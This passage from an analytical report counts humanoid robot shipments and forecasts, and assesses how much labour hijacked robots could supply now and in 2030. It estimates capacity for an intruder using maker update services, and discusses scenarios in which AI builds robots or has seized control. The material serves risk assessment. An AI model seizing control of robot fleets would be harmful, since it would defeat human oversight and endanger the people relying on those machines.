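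The most likely explanation is that IDC sorts robots by what they do, while SAG sorts them largely by who buys them. If a company bought 50 humanoids to record training data in a mock warehouse, the buyer would be commercial and the setting would look industrial, but the robots would move no goods for customers. IDC would probably not count them as doing real-world work if the mock warehouse had government backing, while SAG could easily do so. IDC and SAG could also differ on robots that greet visitors in a showroom.

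SAG's industrial and commercial category probably includes many robots that collect data or stand in displays. This is an inference, because TechRepublic doesn't define the category, but SAG's other figures support it. SAG attributes 31% of shipments to Unitree and says research, education and performances still make up a meaningful part of Unitree's business. If two-thirds of Unitree's robots went to those uses, about 87% of the other makers' robots combined would have to be industrial or commercial for the overall share to reach 70%. That is hard to believe under a narrower definition of the category.

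Other estimates are closer to IDC's. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, data and research above 60%, with manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5%. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports a finding by the research firm Interact Analysis that only around 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 were in real-world applications. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October that the number actually working was in the low thousands. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, is more optimistic and attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories. Even if she is right, fewer than half of the robots may be doing productive work, because some of those in factories may still be on trial or collecting data.

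IDC's share is therefore the better starting point for estimating labour, but it may still be too high, because IDC (2026) described factory and logistics use in 2025 as early pilots. IDC, Counterpoint and Interact Analysis all sell market research, mostly to people with an interest in the market, but they have no obvious reason to understate how many robots are at work.

### Where they are and who makes them

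Most humanoids are in China. The country accounted for more than 19,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, or 77.9% of the global total, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). SAG attributes more than 85% of demand to Chinese customers.

Chinese companies dominate production even more. They made about 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*) and more than 97% in SAG's. If Chinese customers buy only Chinese robots, the gap between IDC's two percentages implies that Chinese companies exported about 4,000 humanoids in six months, many times the number of Digits working worldwide. The American restrictions of July 2026 apply only to new models, so some of these exports can still reach the United States.

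AgiBot and Unitree supply most of the robots. IDC put AgiBot's share at about 35%, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), while SAG and Counterpoint both put it at 44% and Unitree's at about 31%. AgiBot sells more to industry, while Unitree's small G1 goes mainly to laboratories and schools. The rest of the market is fragmented. A Chinese vice-minister said that companies in China had released more than 330 humanoid products in 2025.

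Even the highest of these counts is a small fraction of the number of conventional robots. The International Federation of Robotics estimated that factories had about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024 and had installed 542,000 that year. IDC's two counts add up to about 43,500 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025, or roughly one for every 107 industrial robots.

Someone who wanted to redirect robots to new work would therefore find far more arms than humanoids. If only one arm in a hundred had a suitable gripper and a camera, and stood where the new work was, about 46,600 arms would be usable, more than all the humanoids in IDC's counts. Nobody has measured the actual share, but anyone who argues that humanoids already add a large new danger has to explain why a hijacker would prefer them to arms, which are a hundred times as numerous.

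### How much work they could do now

IDC's shares imply that makers have shipped about 10,500 humanoids for real-world work since the start of 2025 (16% of 18,500, or about 3,000, plus 30% of 25,000, or 7,500). If each does half as much work as a full-time person, they supply roughly 5,000 worker-equivalents of labour today.

The figure of one half is an assumption, and the site records don't show whether it is right. Apollo's 96% in trials and the seat-belt robot's speed suggest a higher figure for well-prepared tasks. Digit's eight-hour days at Cheraw suggest a lower one, because robots should gain much of their advantage from working longer hours than people. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person, so a robot working eight hours a day would do between 0.1 and 0.33 of a worker's job, before accounting for failures.

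| Robots included | Number | Each does 0.1 of a person's work | Each does 0.5 | Each does 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and warehousing, first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's shares | 4,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Real-world work since the start of 2025, by IDC's shares | 10,500 | 1,050 | 5,250 | 10,500 |
| Industrial and commercial, first half of 2026, by SAG's share | 13,400 | 1,340 | 6,700 | 13,400 |
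| Every humanoid in IDC's counts since the start of 2025 | 43,500 | 4,350 | 21,750 | 43,500 |

The last row includes robots regardless of how they are used, because their previous use wouldn't matter to a hijacker. A humanoid in a university laboratory is as vulnerable to hijacking as one in a warehouse, and perhaps more so. But many of the robots in this row are small, and the count is based on the assumption that they all still work, although Figure has already retired the robots it sent to BMW. Robots that Tesla has built since June would add to every row if they were doing useful work, but most are not.

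GXO alone has more than 150,000 staff, according to 商傳媒. If about 5,000 humanoids are at work worldwide, as the central estimate suggests, together they would replace about one in thirty of those staff. Even the highest figure in the table, 43,500, is less than a third of GXO's workforce.

These figures also describe the jobs that the robots already do. Their retaskable capacity is lower, because no single controller commands all the robots and most would do worse at a new job. AgiBot's update service probably gives access to more of the working robots than any other single route. If an intruder used it to reach 35% of the 10,500 robots, they would control about 3,700. If half of those had bodies suited to the new job and each did a fifth of a person's work, together they would do the work of about 370 people. The robots would be spread over many factories, most of them in China, and the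 owners' staff would be close enough to switch them off.

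## Forecasts of deployment and their record

Humanoids today do the work of roughly 5,000 people, so whether captured robots could matter much depends on how many more robots companies build. At the low end of the forecasts, figures from Interact Analysis imply that fewer than 40,000 new humanoids will be put to real work in 2030. At the high end, one well-known scenario has factories making a million robots a month by mid-2028.

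Forecasters use different methods and have different reasons to be wrong. Robot makers' targets describe what the companies want to do, and announcing them helps to raise money and persuade suppliers to invest. Market research firms count past shipments, ask makers and buyers about their plans, and project the trend forward. Investment banks tend to start from the jobs robots might do and the price at which companies would buy them. Fast scenarios assume that AI reaches a certain level, then estimate how quickly it could build robots. People with nothing to sell rarely forecast robot numbers. Cotra and Lee, for example, gave odds on AI managing without humans, which would take a great many robots, but did not forecast how many there would be in a given year.

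### Musk's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021 and suggested it could go on sale as early as 2023, according to Fortune (2022). In April 2024, he expected the robots to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and to reach other companies in 2025. Three months later, he moved both dates back by about a year (Morris, 2024, *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*).

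Elon Musk gave his most detailed forecast on an investor call in January 2025, transcribed in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025). Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots that year. He doubted the company would make them all, but he was confident that it would make several thousand and that they would be doing useful things by December.

Tesla dropped the plan that summer, according to a report by The Information described in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025). *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025) gives the company's targets differently, as 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. By October 2025, Musk hoped only to start mass production by the end of 2026. Quartz reported that Tesla had built hundreds of robots by that October. In January 2026, Musk admitted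 that none of them was doing useful work, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

| When | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | On sale as early as 2023 | No sales by December 2026 |
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, and at other companies in 2025 | No useful work by January 2026, no outside deliveries |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | Hundreds built in 2025, no outside deliveries |
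| January 2025 | Several thousand built and useful in 2025 | Hundreds built, none useful |
| January 2025 | Outside deliveries perhaps in the second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
| 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Hundreds in 2025, several hundred a week by August 2026 |
| July 2025 | 100,000 a month within 60 months | Due by July 2030 |
| October 2025 | Mass production starting by the end of 2026 | "Early production" announced in October 2026 |
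| October 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Not yet known |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week, after at least another year | Due in late 2027 at the earliest |

Over two and a half years, the date for delivering robots to other companies has slipped by at least two years. Throughout that period, a forecast that outside sales were more than a year away would have been correct.

Musk's forecasts have a better record for factories than for output. On the January 2025 call, he complained that reporters ignore the projects Tesla finishes early, such as its Shanghai factory. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) reports that Tesla also converted its old car lines at Fremont for robots in 46 days. Musk had allowed four months for the whole changeover. But a finished line may make few robots for a long time. Tesla designed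 the Fremont line for a million robots a year and is planning another in Texas for ten million, yet it has not disclosed how many it makes now. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results, notes that the company left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

The target of 20,000 a week is about a million a year. Musk told investors in October 2026 that reaching it would take at least a year, Sellers reports, and in December he put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Even if Tesla makes 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, output would have to grow twentyfold in a year, doubling about every 12 weeks, to reach the target by the end of 2027. That is faster than the tenfold annual growth Musk hoped for in January 2025, when he conceded that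 it might be half an order of magnitude, or about threefold. Those rates would bring output to about 10,000 or 3,200 robots a week at the end of 2027.

Tesla's Model 3 car is a useful precedent. Musk wanted to make 5,000 a week by December 2017, but Tesla didn't reach that rate until the summer of 2018 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, 2026). With a similar delay, Tesla would reach 20,000 Optimus robots a week in mid-2028. But Tesla already knew how to build cars, while almost everything in Optimus is new, which is why Musk warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow". In *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), IDC says it doesn't expect any American humanoid maker to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

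Musk's longer-range targets are harder to dismiss. In July 2025, he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla were not making 100,000 robots a month within 60 months, Teslarati reported. Tesla could meet that target even if it missed every one set for dates up to 2029.

### Figure, Unitree and AgiBot

Chinese makers have done better against their forecasts. AgiBot planned in early 2025 to build up to 5,000 robots that year, about as many as Tesla planned, and IDC later credited it with about 5,200. Wang, Unitree's founder, said in February 2026 that his company might ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids during the year. Research firms put Unitree's first-half shipments at between 5,900 and a little over 7,000, so it should finish in the lower part of Wang's range if it ships at least as many in the second half.

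Figure announced in March 2025 that the first line at its BotQ factory could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and Adcock spoke of building 100,000 in four years. IDC attributes about 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 to Chinese companies, which leaves roughly 1,250 for all other companies, including Figure, Tesla and Agility. Shipment counts may miss robots that makers keep for their own use, as Figure and Tesla do, but IDC's count would have to miss thousands for Figure to be making close to 12,000 a year. Figure gave that number as a capacity, so lower output does not strictly break a promise. Output may also fall short of capacity at Boston Dynamics' planned factory, which is meant to make 30,000 robots a year, according to Electrek.

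AgiBot and Unitree also set an easier target, which was to ship a certain number of robots. A small humanoid that a university buys for research counts in full towards it. Musk promised several thousand robots doing useful factory work within a year, which no company achieved in 2025. A Chinese maker's target for the coming year is therefore a fair guide to its shipments, but a poor one to how much labour those robots will supply.

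### What the analysts expect

In April 2026, IDC forecast more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026). By September, it had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. The increase of about 240,000 robots is 13 times the number all makers shipped in 2025.

To compare forecasts with different dates, it helps to turn each into a yearly growth rate:

growth per year = (final shipments ÷ starting shipments)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

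IDC counted about 18,500 humanoid robot shipments in 2025. To reach 750,000 in 2030, shipments would have to grow by an average of about 110% a year.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, April 2026 | More than 510,000 shipments in 2030 | About 95% a year from 2025 |
| IDC, September 2026 | More than 750,000 shipments in 2030 | About 110% a year from 2025 |
| Smart Analytics Global, August 2026 | Nearly 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 | About 70% a year from 2026 |
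| Interact Analysis, June 2026 | More than 700,000 shipments for real-world use in 2035 | About 80% a year from roughly 2,000 in 2025 |
| Gartner, January 2026 | Fewer than 20 companies using humanoids in production through 2028 | None, because it counts companies |

Growth slows in all the shipment forecasts. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 was 432% higher than a year earlier, and Interact Analysis found that production rose tenfold in 2025. If 2026 ends near 60,000 shipments, as SAG expects, shipments would need to grow only 88% a year after that to reach even IDC's higher forecast.

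IDC said it raised its forecast because makers are adding capacity, factories and logistics companies are trying more uses, and Chinese companies have begun selling small companion humanoids to individuals, IT之家 reports. The companion robots add to shipments but provide little labour. SAG doesn't expect robots that do general housework to reach a mass market within five years, according to TechRepublic.

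Interact Analysis is more pessimistic about robots as labour. Its analyst, Wang, expects no large commercial turning point until after 2032, and then only if robots become reliable, pay for themselves and operate under clearer regulations. He describes an "impossible triangle" of working without human help, earning a return and handling several kinds of task. A robot that does one job well may justify its price, but one that tries many jobs may still need a person to steer it. On this view, the first robots to sell as labour will be the least useful to a hijacker who wants to give them other tasks.

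Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids past the experimental stage through 2028, and that fewer than 20 will put them into production use in manufacturing or supply chains. Because this is a forecast of how many companies adopt the robots, it is compatible with large shipments. If 19 companies each ran 5,000 humanoids, 95,000 would be at work, and Tesla alone may want more than 5,000. Gartner also expects most deployments to stay in tightly controlled settings, where the robots would get little practice at new tasks.

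The consultancy Bain is more optimistic, and expects humanoids to do a meaningful share of physical jobs within three to five years, at a cost similar to or lower than that of human labour. But it advises most companies not to spend heavily on them yet.

### How earlier bank forecasts turned out

Some bank forecasts of humanoid sales are now old enough for a rough check. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs predicted about 250,000 shipments in 2030, almost all for industrial use. Interact Analysis counts fewer than 2,000 humanoids made in 2024. Growth at a constant yearly rate from 2,000 to Goldman's figure would mean about 4,500 shipments in 2025 and 10,000 in 2026. Makers shipped about 18,500 in 2025 and nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, far above that path.

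Goldman underestimated total humanoid sales but may have slightly overestimated industrial use. Counterpoint's shares imply that about 4,000 humanoids went into manufacturing, warehousing and logistics in the first half of 2026. A second half at the same rate would bring the total to 8,000, below the 10,000 on Goldman's path.

Bank of America predicted in 2025 that makers would ship 18,000 humanoids that year, which almost exactly matched IDC's count. It also predicted a million in 2030. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast of humanoid sales in China for the year, from 14,000 to 28,000. IDC had counted more than 19,000 there by the end of June, so even the doubled forecast will probably be too low.

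These are only a few forecasts, and most looked a year ahead or less, but they suggest that banks have not exaggerated shipments the way Musk exaggerated Optimus. An investor's forecast of 500,000 or more robots in 2030 is not necessarily salesmanship, since forecasts that sounded similarly bold in 2024 turned out to be too low. The record gives no similar support to forecasts of useful work, because so few forecasters forecast it separately from sales.

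### What could slow the growth

The most obvious risk to IDC's forecast is that too few workplaces and homes will buy humanoids. At the rate of early 2026, research, education, shows and government data centres take about 34,500 a year. If that rose to 100,000 in 2030, makers would still have to sell 650,000 to workplaces and homes to reach the forecast of 750,000. That is 43 times the roughly 15,000 a year that now go to real-world work.

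Existing commercial demand is also weaker than it looks. Wang found that government subsidies, strategic investments and ties between suppliers drove most real-world projects at the end of 2025. A parts maker that invests in a humanoid company and then tries ten of its robots has different motives from a warehouse that buys them to save money. Some of these orders would disappear if the subsidies ended.

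Price could hold back demand too. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Optimus would cost Tesla less than $20,000 to make once output passed a million a year. Schurman reports that some analysts expect the first robots to cost $50,000 to $100,000. Tesla needs large sales to reach the lower cost, but high early prices may prevent them. It can avoid this problem for a while by using the robots itself.

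Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk said that its production line would move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". The hands limit production most. *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that people still assemble more than 100 screws and small components in each hand. At 20,000 robots a week, that would be more than four million pieces a week. If each took a minute, Tesla would need about 1,700 full-time workers. A large carmaker could hire that many, so manual assembly alone wouldn't stop Tesla. Making hands that last is harder, because hiring more workers wouldn't make the design more durable.

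Interact Analysis calls the lack of established safety standards a key obstacle to using humanoids around people. A standard could speed up sales if it made clear what makers should build, or delay them if existing robots couldn't meet it. Until one exists, many buyers will have to enclose the robot, as Schaeffler did, which removes much of the reason for buying one shaped like a person.

The American restrictions on foreign-made robots will probably change where humanoids go more than how many there are. In IDC's worst case, in which the restrictions last until 2030, American humanoid shipments would be 41% below its earlier forecast in 2027 and 58% below it in 2030. American makers would suffer along with their Chinese rivals, because they rely on Chinese parts. Final assembly in the United States doesn't solve this. In *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026), IDC expects companies to move assembly closer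 to home well before they move component production.

In IDC's model, Chinese makers redirect their robots to Europe and other open markets, while the forecast for China barely changes. A month after publishing this model, IDC raised its world forecast to 750,000 robots, so it evidently doesn't think the restrictions will stop global growth. China could do more damage by cutting off exports of motors or magnets.

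### Scenarios in which AI builds the robots

Market forecasts assume that people will go on designing robots, running the factories and deciding whether to buy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines what would happen if AI could do all the thinking this work requires. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers, and physical output would rise perhaps tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots would replace the workers, and factories would build the robots and machines for more factories. Forethought estimates that this robot economy could double about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. A later stage would use molecular-scale manufacturing and grow faster still.

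IDC forecasts that annual shipments will grow by 110% a year, so doubling once a year is no faster. But IDC's forecast covers five years and starts from a tiny base. Such growth normally slows when a product runs short of buyers, workers or parts. In Forethought's scenario, robots would supply the labour to build more robots, so the doubling could continue even with hundreds of millions already in use. A fleet of one million that doubled every year would pass a billion in ten years.

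*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. In it, AI far exceeds the best humans at intellectual work by the end of 2027, and in 2028 the United States and China create special economic zones where AI can build without the usual regulations. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The story projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, counting driverless vehicles and specialised factory equipment as well as humanoids.

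A million a month is roughly 240 times the average monthly shipments of humanoids in the first half of 2026, though the million includes other machines. Production would have to double about every ten weeks from the end of 2026 to grow that much by mid-2028, which is slightly faster than Tesla's target requires. Tesla's experience with hands is a reason to doubt this pace, since an AI might design a better gearbox in an afternoon and still wait months for the machines that cut its gears. In the scenario, governments address this problem by giving the AI whole car factories and their skilled workers. No government has yet tried anything similar with robots.

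Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower process. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. Their argument is about AI in general, but the humanoid record fits it fairly well. After three years with Digit, GXO is only now preparing to use it at two more sites.

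GXO also had good technical reasons to go slowly, since Digit had not yet paid for itself. The test of organisational delay will be whether companies still take years to rearrange their work around a robot that clearly saves money. Organisations may also cause much less delay on some routes to large numbers of robots than on others. Tesla can build robots, own them and use them in its own factories without persuading any customer. A government that put AI in charge of an industrial zone could skip even more of the usual decisions. An AI that had already seized control wouldn't have to wait for companies to reorganise, but it would still have to wait for parts such as gears.

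### Capacity in 2030

To see how much labour these forecasts imply, we have to estimate how many of the shipped robots will be in use, and how many of those could do a different job. The estimates below assume that a humanoid lasts three years, so the robots in use at the end of 2030 are those shipped from 2028 to 2030.

The low case uses Interact Analysis's figures of about 2,000 real-world shipments in 2025 and 700,000 in 2035. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those years would give about 12,000 shipments in 2028, 21,000 in 2029 and 37,000 in 2030, or about 70,000 over the three years. These estimates may be too high, because Interact Analysis expects the strongest growth after 2032, or too low, because IDC's count of robots doing real work in 2026 already exceeds what this growth rate would give for that year.

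The high case uses IDC's forecast of 110% annual growth, which would bring total shipments from 2028 to 2030 to about 1.28 million. If 60% of those robots went to real work, twice the share in early 2026, about 770,000 would be at work.

The table again assumes that a robot doing its usual job does half as much work as a full-time person. For a hijacker, it reuses the earlier AgiBot example, in which someone gains control of 35% of the working robots, half of those have bodies that suit the new job, and each suitable robot does a fifth of a person's work. The last row assumes a much better controller, with each suitable robot doing as much as a person.

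| At the end of 2030 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids at real work | 70,000 | 770,000 |
| Worker-equivalents in their usual jobs | 35,000 | 385,000 |
| Worker-equivalents on a hijacker's new job | 2,450 | 27,000 |
| The same, with a much better controller | 12,250 | 135,000 |

The same calculation for 2026 gave about 370 worker-equivalents on a new job, so retaskable capacity would grow about sevenfold in the low case and seventyfold in the high case. Both would still be economically small. Bain expects the world to be short of nearly eight million manufacturing workers by 2030, and the humanoids in the high case would fill about 5% of that gap while doing their usual jobs. Even with the better controller, a hijacker in the high case would have a workforce slightly smaller than GXO's.

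A workforce of that size could still do a great deal in the right place, such as keeping a group of power stations and data centres running. But if the new job were repairing turbines and only one robot in a hundred had a suitable body, the 135,000 would fall to 2,700.

These estimates leave out robots in laboratories, shows and homes, which a hijacker could also use. Many are small, but the full-size ones in laboratories may be the easiest to redirect, because researchers keep giving them new tasks. In the high case, these places would have about 510,000 humanoids. If a fifth were full-size and a hijacker used them as in the table's third row, they would add about 3,600 worker-equivalents.

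Using Tesla's target would change the estimate far more than switching between the Interact Analysis and IDC figures. At 20,000 a week from the start of 2028, Tesla would build about 3.1 million robots by the end of 2030, and whoever controlled its update system might command nearly all of them. If half of the robots suited the new job and each did a fifth of a person's work, they would provide about 310,000 worker-equivalents. If Tesla met only a tenth of its target, the total would be 31,000, still more than a hijacker with an equally good controller would have in the high case.

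A smaller version of this fleet could exist within a year. According to 易, Tesla plans to have its first 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks repeatedly in what it calls the Optimus Academy, using demonstrations, video and reinforcement learning. At 1,000 robots a week, Tesla could build them in 10 to 20 weeks. On the same assumptions, someone who commanded all 20,000 would have about 2,000 worker-equivalents, nearly as many as in the low case for the whole world in 2030. These robots would also have spent their time learning new jobs.
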